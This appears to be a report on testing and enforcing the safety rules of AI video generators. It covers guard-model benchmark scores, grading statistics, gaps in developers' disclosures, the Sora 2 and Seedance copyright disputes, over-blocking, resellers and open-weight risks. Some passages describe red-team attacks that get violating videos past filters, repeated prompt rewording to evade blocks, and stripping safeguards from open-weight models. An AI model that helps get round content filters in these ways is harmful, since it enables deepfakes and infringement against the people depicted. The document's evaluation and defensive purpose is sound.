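Over the whole benchmark, Qwen3-Omni caught 61.35 percent of the attacks and GuardReasoner-Omni caught 71.50 percent. Six other guards, none of which could process every kind of input, caught between 9.72 and 59.58 percent. The researchers' own guard, PerceptGuard, caught 86.06 percent. Its training data excluded the benchmark's scenarios but included examples of some of the published attack methods used to build the benchmark. It might do less well against a method it wasn't trained on.

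All 11,024 requests are attacks, so a guard that blocked everything would score 100 percent. The researchers therefore also tested the guards on 550 harmless requests. GuardReasoner-Omni wrongly flagged 24.00 percent of them, Qwen3-Omni 10.18 percent and PerceptGuard 8.55 percent. GuardReasoner-Omni's high rate of false flags makes its lead over Qwen3-Omni look much less impressive.

### Who should grade the videos

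The researchers first tried having AI models grade the videos. Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite all agreed on only 62.29 percent of the videos, and people checking the results found that the models missed harm that depended on picture and sound together. The three human experts all agreed on 96.26 percent, so the researchers used their verdicts instead.

High agreement can come partly from chance. The experts labeled about three-quarters of the videos harmful, and two people who labeled at random in that proportion would agree about 63 percent of the time. In fact, any two of the experts agreed on 97.51 percent. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement rises above chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

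κ = (0.9751 − 0.6278) ÷ (1 − 0.6278) ≈ 0.933

The three experts' agreement was excellent, but they could have agreed and still been wrong. They had the same training and received a description of the intended harm with each video, which could have nudged all three toward seeing it. They also judged only that harm, so a video labeled "safe" might have contained something else objectionable.

Human grading is slow. Three verdicts on 32,592 videos come to 97,776 judgments, or more than 540 hours of work at 20 seconds each. A developer that tests every new version will need automated graders for most of it, and small grading errors matter a lot when violations are rare. Suppose 2 percent of delivered videos break a rule. An AI grader recognizes 90 percent of the violations and 95 percent of the acceptable videos. It will report

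0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7 percent,

more than three times the true rate. The developer can correct this if people grade a random sample of the same videos, because the sample shows how often the AI grader errs in each direction:

true rate = (reported rate + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 2 percent.

The correction works only while the error rates stay the same. A new generator with more realistic sound, for instance, could lead the grader to make errors that didn't appear in the old sample. People should therefore grade a fresh sample for each major version, along with every case on which the AI graders disagree.

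### What OpenAI and Google publish

For Sora 2, OpenAI gives two rates for each of six categories but doesn't give the number of cases for any of them. Readers can't calculate the sampling error or tell how many of the verdicts came from people. OpenAI also published no rates for child safety, fraud or nonsexual misuse of a likeness. In the card for the first Sora, OpenAI did give approximate sample sizes and write out its formula.

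Google explains its testing procedure for Veo 3 more fully but gives no violation rates, and Google DeepMind's first card for Gemini Omni Flash gives none either. The company revises these documents often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists an August update for Omni Flash and a separate card for Omni 1.2 Flash, dated November 5, the day Nangia announced it. Anyone quoting a result should therefore name the version it belongs to.

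Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) reports that the model was preferred to Veo 3.1 Fast in 54.6 percent of comparisons over 1,000 text prompts and 47.2 percent over 646 prompts with images. But it covers safety in one sentence, which reports that Google saw no regression from Veo 3.1. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the test. If each model faced 200 violating cases, a rise from four misses to eight could easily be due to chance, so Google could see "no regression" even if the miss rate had doubled.

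Google publishes somewhat more for its text models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* gives automated safety scores as changes from the previous model, such as −3.9 percent for text. These scores show the trend but not how often either model breaks the rules.

Developers have some reason to withhold test results, because a detailed list of weak spots would help attackers and a company that uses a harder test looks worse than a rival with an easy one. Neither is a good reason to withhold sample sizes or overall rates. An attacker would learn almost nothing from OpenAI's table about how to get a forbidden video, and developers can publish weaknesses after fixing them.

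### What a credible report should contain

Readers should be able to redo the million-request calculation with their own assumptions and judge how far to trust the result. An entry for one rule might look like this, with invented numbers:

> This test measured how well generator 3.2, with the production filters of November 24, follows the November 20 policy's rule against repeated injury to a person who can no longer resist. A separate team wrote paired requests that nobody had used for tuning. With safeguards off, the generator made 3,000 violating and 3,000 permitted videos from them. The safeguards blocked 2,865 of the violating videos (95.5 percent, interval 94.7 to 96.2) and allowed 2,940 of the permitted ones (98.0 percent, interval 97.4 to 98.4). Three people graded every video, and all three agreed on 94 percent. The safeguards did worst on requests that combined a photograph with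 a voice recording, blocking 370 of 420 violating videos. In a separate test of the complete system, red-teamers with 20 attempts per request obtained a violating video for 31 of 100 requests.

The last figure matters because users can try again. If each attempt at a violent video had a 4.9 percent chance of getting through, as in Sora 2's violence row, someone who made 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks a scene once will usually block it again, so the developer has to measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly. That rate also depends on how many refusals the service allows before it stops a user from continuing.

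## Enforcing and revising the rules after release

After release, a developer has to handle requests its testers never thought of, from users who change their approach when a filter blocks them. It needs ways to find violations, penalize the people responsible, correct its own mistakes and work out which part of the system to change.

### Reports, penalties and appeals

For Sora 2, OpenAI accepted reports in the app and applied its rules to comments, profiles and messages as well as videos. The wider scope is useful because even when a clip of a classmate dancing is harmless, the comments under it can be harassment.

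User reports mostly concern clips that many people see. A popular satirical video may attract hundreds of reports from people who dislike the joke, while nobody reports a faked nude that its maker keeps in a private library. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of delivered clips, including unpublished ones, with the account names removed. If they grade 2,000 clips and find four violations, roughly 0.2 percent of delivered clips break the rules.

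A service should penalize users only for violations that a person has confirmed, except in cases of suspected CSAM, where waiting is too dangerous. A block by a filter is weak evidence of a violation on its own. In OpenAI's test of Sora 2, the violence filter blocked 3 percent of harmless videos. At that rate, a director who generates 200 permitted fight scenes would get about six wrongful blocks, and a service that suspends accounts after three blocks would very probably suspend hers. A service can also fit the penalty to the misuse. For example, someone who animates photographs of strangers could lose the ability to upload pictures but keep the rest of the account.

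A user whose clip is judged to break the specification needs a notice that identifies the clip, quotes the clause it broke and explains how to appeal. A different reviewer should decide the appeal without seeing the first verdict.

Appeals give the developer evidence about its filters, but they can exaggerate the share of blocks that are wrong. In the earlier example of a million requests, the filter correctly blocked 9,510 violent videos and wrongly blocked 29,700 permitted ones, so 76 percent of its blocks were wrong. Suppose users appeal 5 percent of the wrong blocks and 2 percent of the correct ones, because users with a good case are more likely to complain. Reviewers would receive about 1,675 appeals, or 84 hours of work at three minutes each, and 89 percent of the appeals should succeed.

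### Keeping an incident log

The team should record every confirmed failure in an incident log, along with the inputs, filter scores, reviewers' verdict and repair. The log should also include the versions of the rule, filter and model. Without these, the team can't tell whether a complaint in October is about a fault it fixed in September.

A developer should group the entries in its incident log by product, because a product's earlier failures are otherwise easy to lose. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might. OECD's *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation* (2026) treated reports from Japan in February as an incident, because people were already making and sharing unauthorized videos of characters such as Detective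 Conan. Six weeks later, OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026) covered the international release of the same model and noted that nobody had yet reported actual harm. The monitor uses AI to write these entries and assesses what each news article reports, so an entry about a new release can omit earlier harm from the same product.

### Finding the fault

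When a bad clip gets through, the team should check the written rule before tightening the filter, which is the quickest response but may be the wrong one. Two reviewers who haven't seen the filter's scores judge the clip by the rule alone. If they disagree, or agree that the rule permits a clip that has plainly hurt someone, the rule needs revising. If they agree that the rule forbids the clip, the team checks how the filter handled it. The team then runs the original request, say, 50 times with the safeguards off to see how often the generator produces the violation.

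| What the team finds | Likely fault | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree, or the rule permits a harmful clip | Rule | Rewrite the clause and add a pair of examples |
| The rule forbids a clip that hurts nobody | Rule | Add an exception |
| The filter scored a forbidden clip just below the threshold | Filter | Lower the threshold and measure over-blocking again |
| The filter gave a forbidden clip a very low score | Filter | Train and test it on similar clips |
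| The log contains no filter score | Deployment | Send every request through the check |
| Innocent prompts often lead to violations with safeguards off | Model | Retrain or edit the generator, with a stricter filter meanwhile |

A single clip can reveal several faults. If the generator adds a severed hand to a cooking lesson and the output filter passes it, both need repair. Fixing only the filter would protect viewers, but the user's cooking videos would still be blocked whenever the generator added gore she hadn't requested.

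Outsiders can't see the scores, but the speed of a fix can suggest how it was made. *Seedance 2.0 and the New AI Hollywood Playbook* recounts that Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter about its image generator Nano Banana on December 10, 2025. Two days later, users could no longer generate Disney characters. That is very little time to retrain and test a large model, so Google almost certainly changed a filter, and the model could probably still draw the characters. The speed also suggests that Google could have blocked them before the launch. According to the article, developers have a reason to wait, because famous characters give a new model free publicity.

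### Sora 2's rule on characters

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, people had to opt in before anyone could use their likeness, but studios had to opt out if they didn't want their characters in users' videos. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, soon complained that infringing videos had spread on Sora and across social media.

This was mainly a fault in the rule. The rule allowed cartoon heroes whose owners hadn't opted out, so a more accurate filter would have delivered the same clip.

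On October 3, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised rightsholders "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the opt-in rule for likeness, as Piracy Monitor's *Warned against uncontrolled infringement* reported. He also planned to share some revenue with owners who wanted users to generate their characters. The MPA replied that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the rightsholders'.

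The MPA had the stronger case, since OpenAI chose to offer the characters and stood to earn money from them. Opt-out also makes every owner watch every new service and object in time, even a part-time webcomic artist who doesn't have lawyers to do it as Disney does. The best argument for opt-out is that it leaves room for fan videos and parodies, which many owners tolerate but few would bother to license.

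Opt-in is harder to enforce than opt-out because the filter has to recognize every protected character except the licensed ones, rather than only those whose owners have objected. No developer has a complete list of protected characters. The generator is unlikely to have learned a small webcomic's hero well enough to draw him from a name, so the main risk for small creators comes from uploaded drawings. A developer could ask users to confirm that they have the right to upload a drawing, and let artists register their characters without hiring a lawyer.

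OpenAI had little time to try revenue sharing. A licensing deal with Disney collapsed before OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026).

### Seedance and the film studios

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop went viral. Disney accused the company of maintaining a pirate library of its characters, and ByteDance promised restrictions, according to The Decoder (2026). On February 20, the Motion Picture Association (MPA) sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company. According to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026), the MPA was still finding infringing clips on social media and wanted "far more than general statements".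 It gave ByteDance a week to confirm in writing the specific steps it had taken.

Asking for specific steps was sensible because outsiders can test a claim such as "we block uploads that contain real faces" but not a promise to respect intellectual property.

ByteDance had planned a global release for mid-March but shelved it while its engineers built safeguards, according to The Decoder. Two American senators called on the company to shut the model down. Their statement, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, published by Senator Blackburn's office, quoted a complaint that Seedance had made a near-exact copy of an expensive shot from the film *F1* for nine cents. The model may have memorized the shot, or someone may have uploaded the original as a reference input, which would be a matter for the input filter. ByteDance could find out which happened by checking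 its log of the request.

Seedance 2.0 returned in late March through CapCut, ByteDance's video editor. ByteDance had worked with an outside red-teaming company. It now blocked uploads with real faces and unauthorized copyrighted characters, monitored for violations, and added visible and hidden marks to every clip. Since the version number stayed the same and these measures act on inputs and outputs, they look like repairs to the filters. The Next Web cited tests in which creative prompts still produced "likeness-adjacent" figures, which evoke an actor or character without being exact copies. Evidently the model could still use what it had learned about those actors and characters. The rule may also have been at fault if it didn't define how close a resemblance has to be to count as a violation.

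The next version, Seedance 2.5, came out on July 31. On August 17, ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding on safeguards for Seedance and the image generator Seedream. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reported that it covers their use in TikTok, CapCut and the creative platform Dreamina, among other services. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) relayed the MPA's statement that ByteDance had acted on its feedback. But TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* noted that the two sides didn't readily share details. By August the MPA may well have had the specifics it had demanded in February, but they weren't public.

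Independent testing could make up for some of that secrecy. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a brief on a Deadline exclusive, reported research in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to copy Hollywood material. The brief doesn't name the researchers or give the number of attempts, so the finding is encouraging but hard to evaluate. Even if a model blocked all 20 attempts in a test, up to about 14 percent of similar attempts could still succeed.

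A convincing comparison would run the same requests on both versions through the same app. Some requests would describe characters without naming them, and others would include uploaded pictures. The test would also need permitted requests, such as an original superhero or a character whose copyright has expired, because otherwise a model that refused every superhero would score well. Even then, outsiders couldn't tell whether ByteDance had improved the filters or the training data.

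### When the service blocks too much

Developers hear about missed violations from studios, journalists and regulators. A wrongly blocked user usually gives up, so the developer has to look for over-blocking. With Seedance, for example, Hollywood complained about what the model allowed, while paying users in China complained that the new filters caused trouble with harmless prompts, according to The Decoder.

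The best research on how users experience enforcement is a study Lan Gao and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. They found that most AI tools' policies listed forbidden content carefully but scattered the guidance across terms of service, FAQs and support pages. Few explained how to report a problem or appeal a decision. According to the University of Chicago's summary, users in the Reddit posts they studied described generic explanations that didn't reveal what had gone wrong or how to fix it. The outcome of a request sometimes seemed to depend on the account that sent it. Where appeals existed, they could be very slow.

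When a refusal gives no reason, the user doesn't know what to correct. A filmmaker whose prompt includes the word "shoot" and an actor's photograph can't tell whether to change the word, the photograph or the whole scene. If she tries twelve reworded prompts, she looks much like someone probing the filter for weaknesses. A service that treats repeated attempts as suspicious could then penalize her for its own failure to explain the refusal.

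Gao told the university that limited technology and opaque disclosure had hampered users' creativity and sense of agency. Her team recommended clearer policies, useful feedback and a larger role for users in reports and appeals, and suggested publishing the lists of banned terms. Publishing the child-safety terms would help offenders more than anyone else. Publishing a list of blocked film characters would do little harm, since the names are already well known, and would spare fans many wasted attempts.

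To measure over-blocking, a developer can have people grade a random sample of blocked requests every week. It can also count the users who never return after their first block. That count includes people who wanted something forbidden, but a sudden rise after a filter update is a good reason to look at the sample. ByteDance could have used both measures in March.

### Apps, APIs and resellers

Enforcement for the same model can differ considerably depending on how a user reaches it. In its own app, the developer knows the account, sees every attempt and can explain a refusal. Through an API, it sees the business customer's traffic but may not know which of that customer's users sent a request. A reseller that offers several companies' models adds another intermediary between the developer and the user.

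| | Developer's app | API customer's product | Reseller of several models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees one user's repeated attempts | Developer | Customer | Reseller |
| Who knows why a filter blocked a clip | Developer | Developer, and the customer if the error code explains it | Developer of the model |
| Who can close the user's account | Developer | Customer | Reseller |
| Who can change a wrong decision | Developer | Developer | Developer of the model, after the reseller escalates |

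Scenario, a reseller of image and video models, says in *Content Policy & Copyright* (2026) that each provider sets and enforces its own rules and may change them without notice. Scenario can't see why a provider rejected a prompt and can't override the decision, but it can pass complaints on to the provider. Some blocked requests return an error message, and others fail without output.

Even companies that own a character can have trouble generating it. Scenario warns game studios that automated classifiers, especially Google's, can't distinguish a studio's licensed character from an infringing copy. Scenario offers verified owners a way to escalate, but Google could solve the problem with a register of character owners linked to their accounts, much like its list of projects approved to depict celebrities.

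Some models on the platform use a milder response. The user receives the clip with a copyright warning and should review it before any commercial use. This is close to the warnings that Gao and colleagues recommended. It suits copyright fairly well because a private clip of a famous robot does little damage, but it would be a terrible response to a sexual fake.

A reseller's interests can also conflict with the developer's rules. Scenario reserves the right to drop a model whose policy becomes too restrictive for its customers, which gives developers another commercial reason to loosen their filters. Scenario also provides an assistant that suggests new wording for blocked prompts. This helps the filmmaker whose prompt was blocked for the word "shoot", but it can also help someone trying to evade a rule.

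When each provider enforces its rules separately, only the reseller can catch a user who tries one model after another. For example, a user might ask Veo for a fake video of his boss, get blocked, try Kling, get blocked again and succeed with a third model. Each provider sees only one of these requests, but the reseller sees all three, so it should look for such patterns and act on them. API customers should do the same, and a developer can help by requiring them to send a coded ID for the user with every request. The developer could then block one abusive user without knowing who he is or cutting off the customer's other users.

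Seedance 2.0 shows how hard it is to apply one rule across every service that offers a model. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists blocking real faces and copyrighted characters as a CapCut feature. The model was also available through Dreamina, two ByteDance cloud services and outside companies such as Higgsfield.ai. A safeguard that exists only in the app doesn't cover people who use the model elsewhere, so the developer should run its most important filters on its own servers, alongside the model.

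### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer ban users or update the filters on their computers. Users can also delete the code that adds watermarks or checks prompts. The attacks described in the previous section succeeded against the open-weight LTX-2 more than 90 percent of the time.

The remaining safeguards are the model's training and the erasure of certain concepts before release, but someone with the weights may recover those concepts. Before publishing the weights, the developer should fine-tune a copy on a small set of permitted adult material and measure how quickly the model regains an erased ability, such as generating nudity. If this takes only an afternoon on one graphics card, the erasure offers little protection.

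A license can forbid uses such as sexual deepfakes. It gives the developer grounds to act against an identifiable company with assets, but it won't stop an anonymous user. Hosting sites can do more, because most people download models from a few well-known ones. They can remove a version that someone has trained to imitate a particular actress, which makes it harder to find, although existing copies survive.

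The law applies to people and businesses whatever software they use. The British offense of distributing models designed to generate CSAM and the EU's ban on nudification systems both cover more than the original developer. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers controls the filters. Scenario, for instance, applies lighter default filtering to the open image model Flux 2 than to the other major image models it offers. Such a company should accept the same duties as a developer with its own app.

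Supporters of open release have good arguments. Nearly everything outsiders know about erasing concepts from video generators comes from experiments on open-weight models, because those experiments require access to the network's internals. With an open model, a studio can keep an unreleased script on its own computers, and a surgeon can make a training film without a violence filter blocking it. Users can also keep a downloaded model after its developer abandons it, whereas Sora's users lost access to theirs.

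The strongest argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo the release. If a hosted model turns out to make convincing sexual fakes from a single photograph, the developer can switch off photo uploads the same day. The developer can't do that for copies of an open-weight model that people run themselves, and the person in the photograph has no service to complain to.

One more open model changes little, as supporters of open release often argue, if it is no better than those offenders already have. But a large improvement in the realism of faces or voices gives offenders something new. A developer should therefore compare its model with the best open-weight alternative and offer it as a hosted service for several months before releasing the weights. The developer can use the incident log from those months to find faults that require changes to the weights and fix them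 before release. If the finished model easily turns a stranger's photograph into a sexual video, the developer should keep the weights private.

### A checklist for outside reviewers

An outside reviewer can do a good deal without the developer's cooperation, using only invented people, volunteers and material that is legal to generate:

1. Send matched permitted and forbidden requests through the app, the API and a reseller. Large differences show that a safeguard covers only some routes.
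2. Repeat each forbidden request 20 times with small changes, and record how many attempts a violation takes and whether the service ever steps in.
3. Report a violating clip and appeal a wrongful block from ordinary accounts. Note how long each answer takes and whether it identifies the rule.
4. Download clips from every route and check them for each mark the developer promises.
5. For an open-weight model, remove the filters, fine-tune a copy briefly and run the tests again.

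With access to the developer's records, the reviewer should also:

6. Choose ten clauses of the specification and ask what enforces each one. If nobody can name a filter, a training step or a review team, the clause is only a statement of intent.
7. Ask for the violation rate in a random sample of delivered clips and the error rate in a random sample of blocked ones, with the number of cases in each.
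8. Pick 20 account penalties at random and check that a person confirmed the violation, that the user received a reason and that any appeal went to a different reviewer.
9. Pick ten entries from the incident log and look for a decision on whether the rule, the filter or the model was at fault. Then repeat the original request to see whether the repair worked, and try a permitted variation to see whether it blocks too much.
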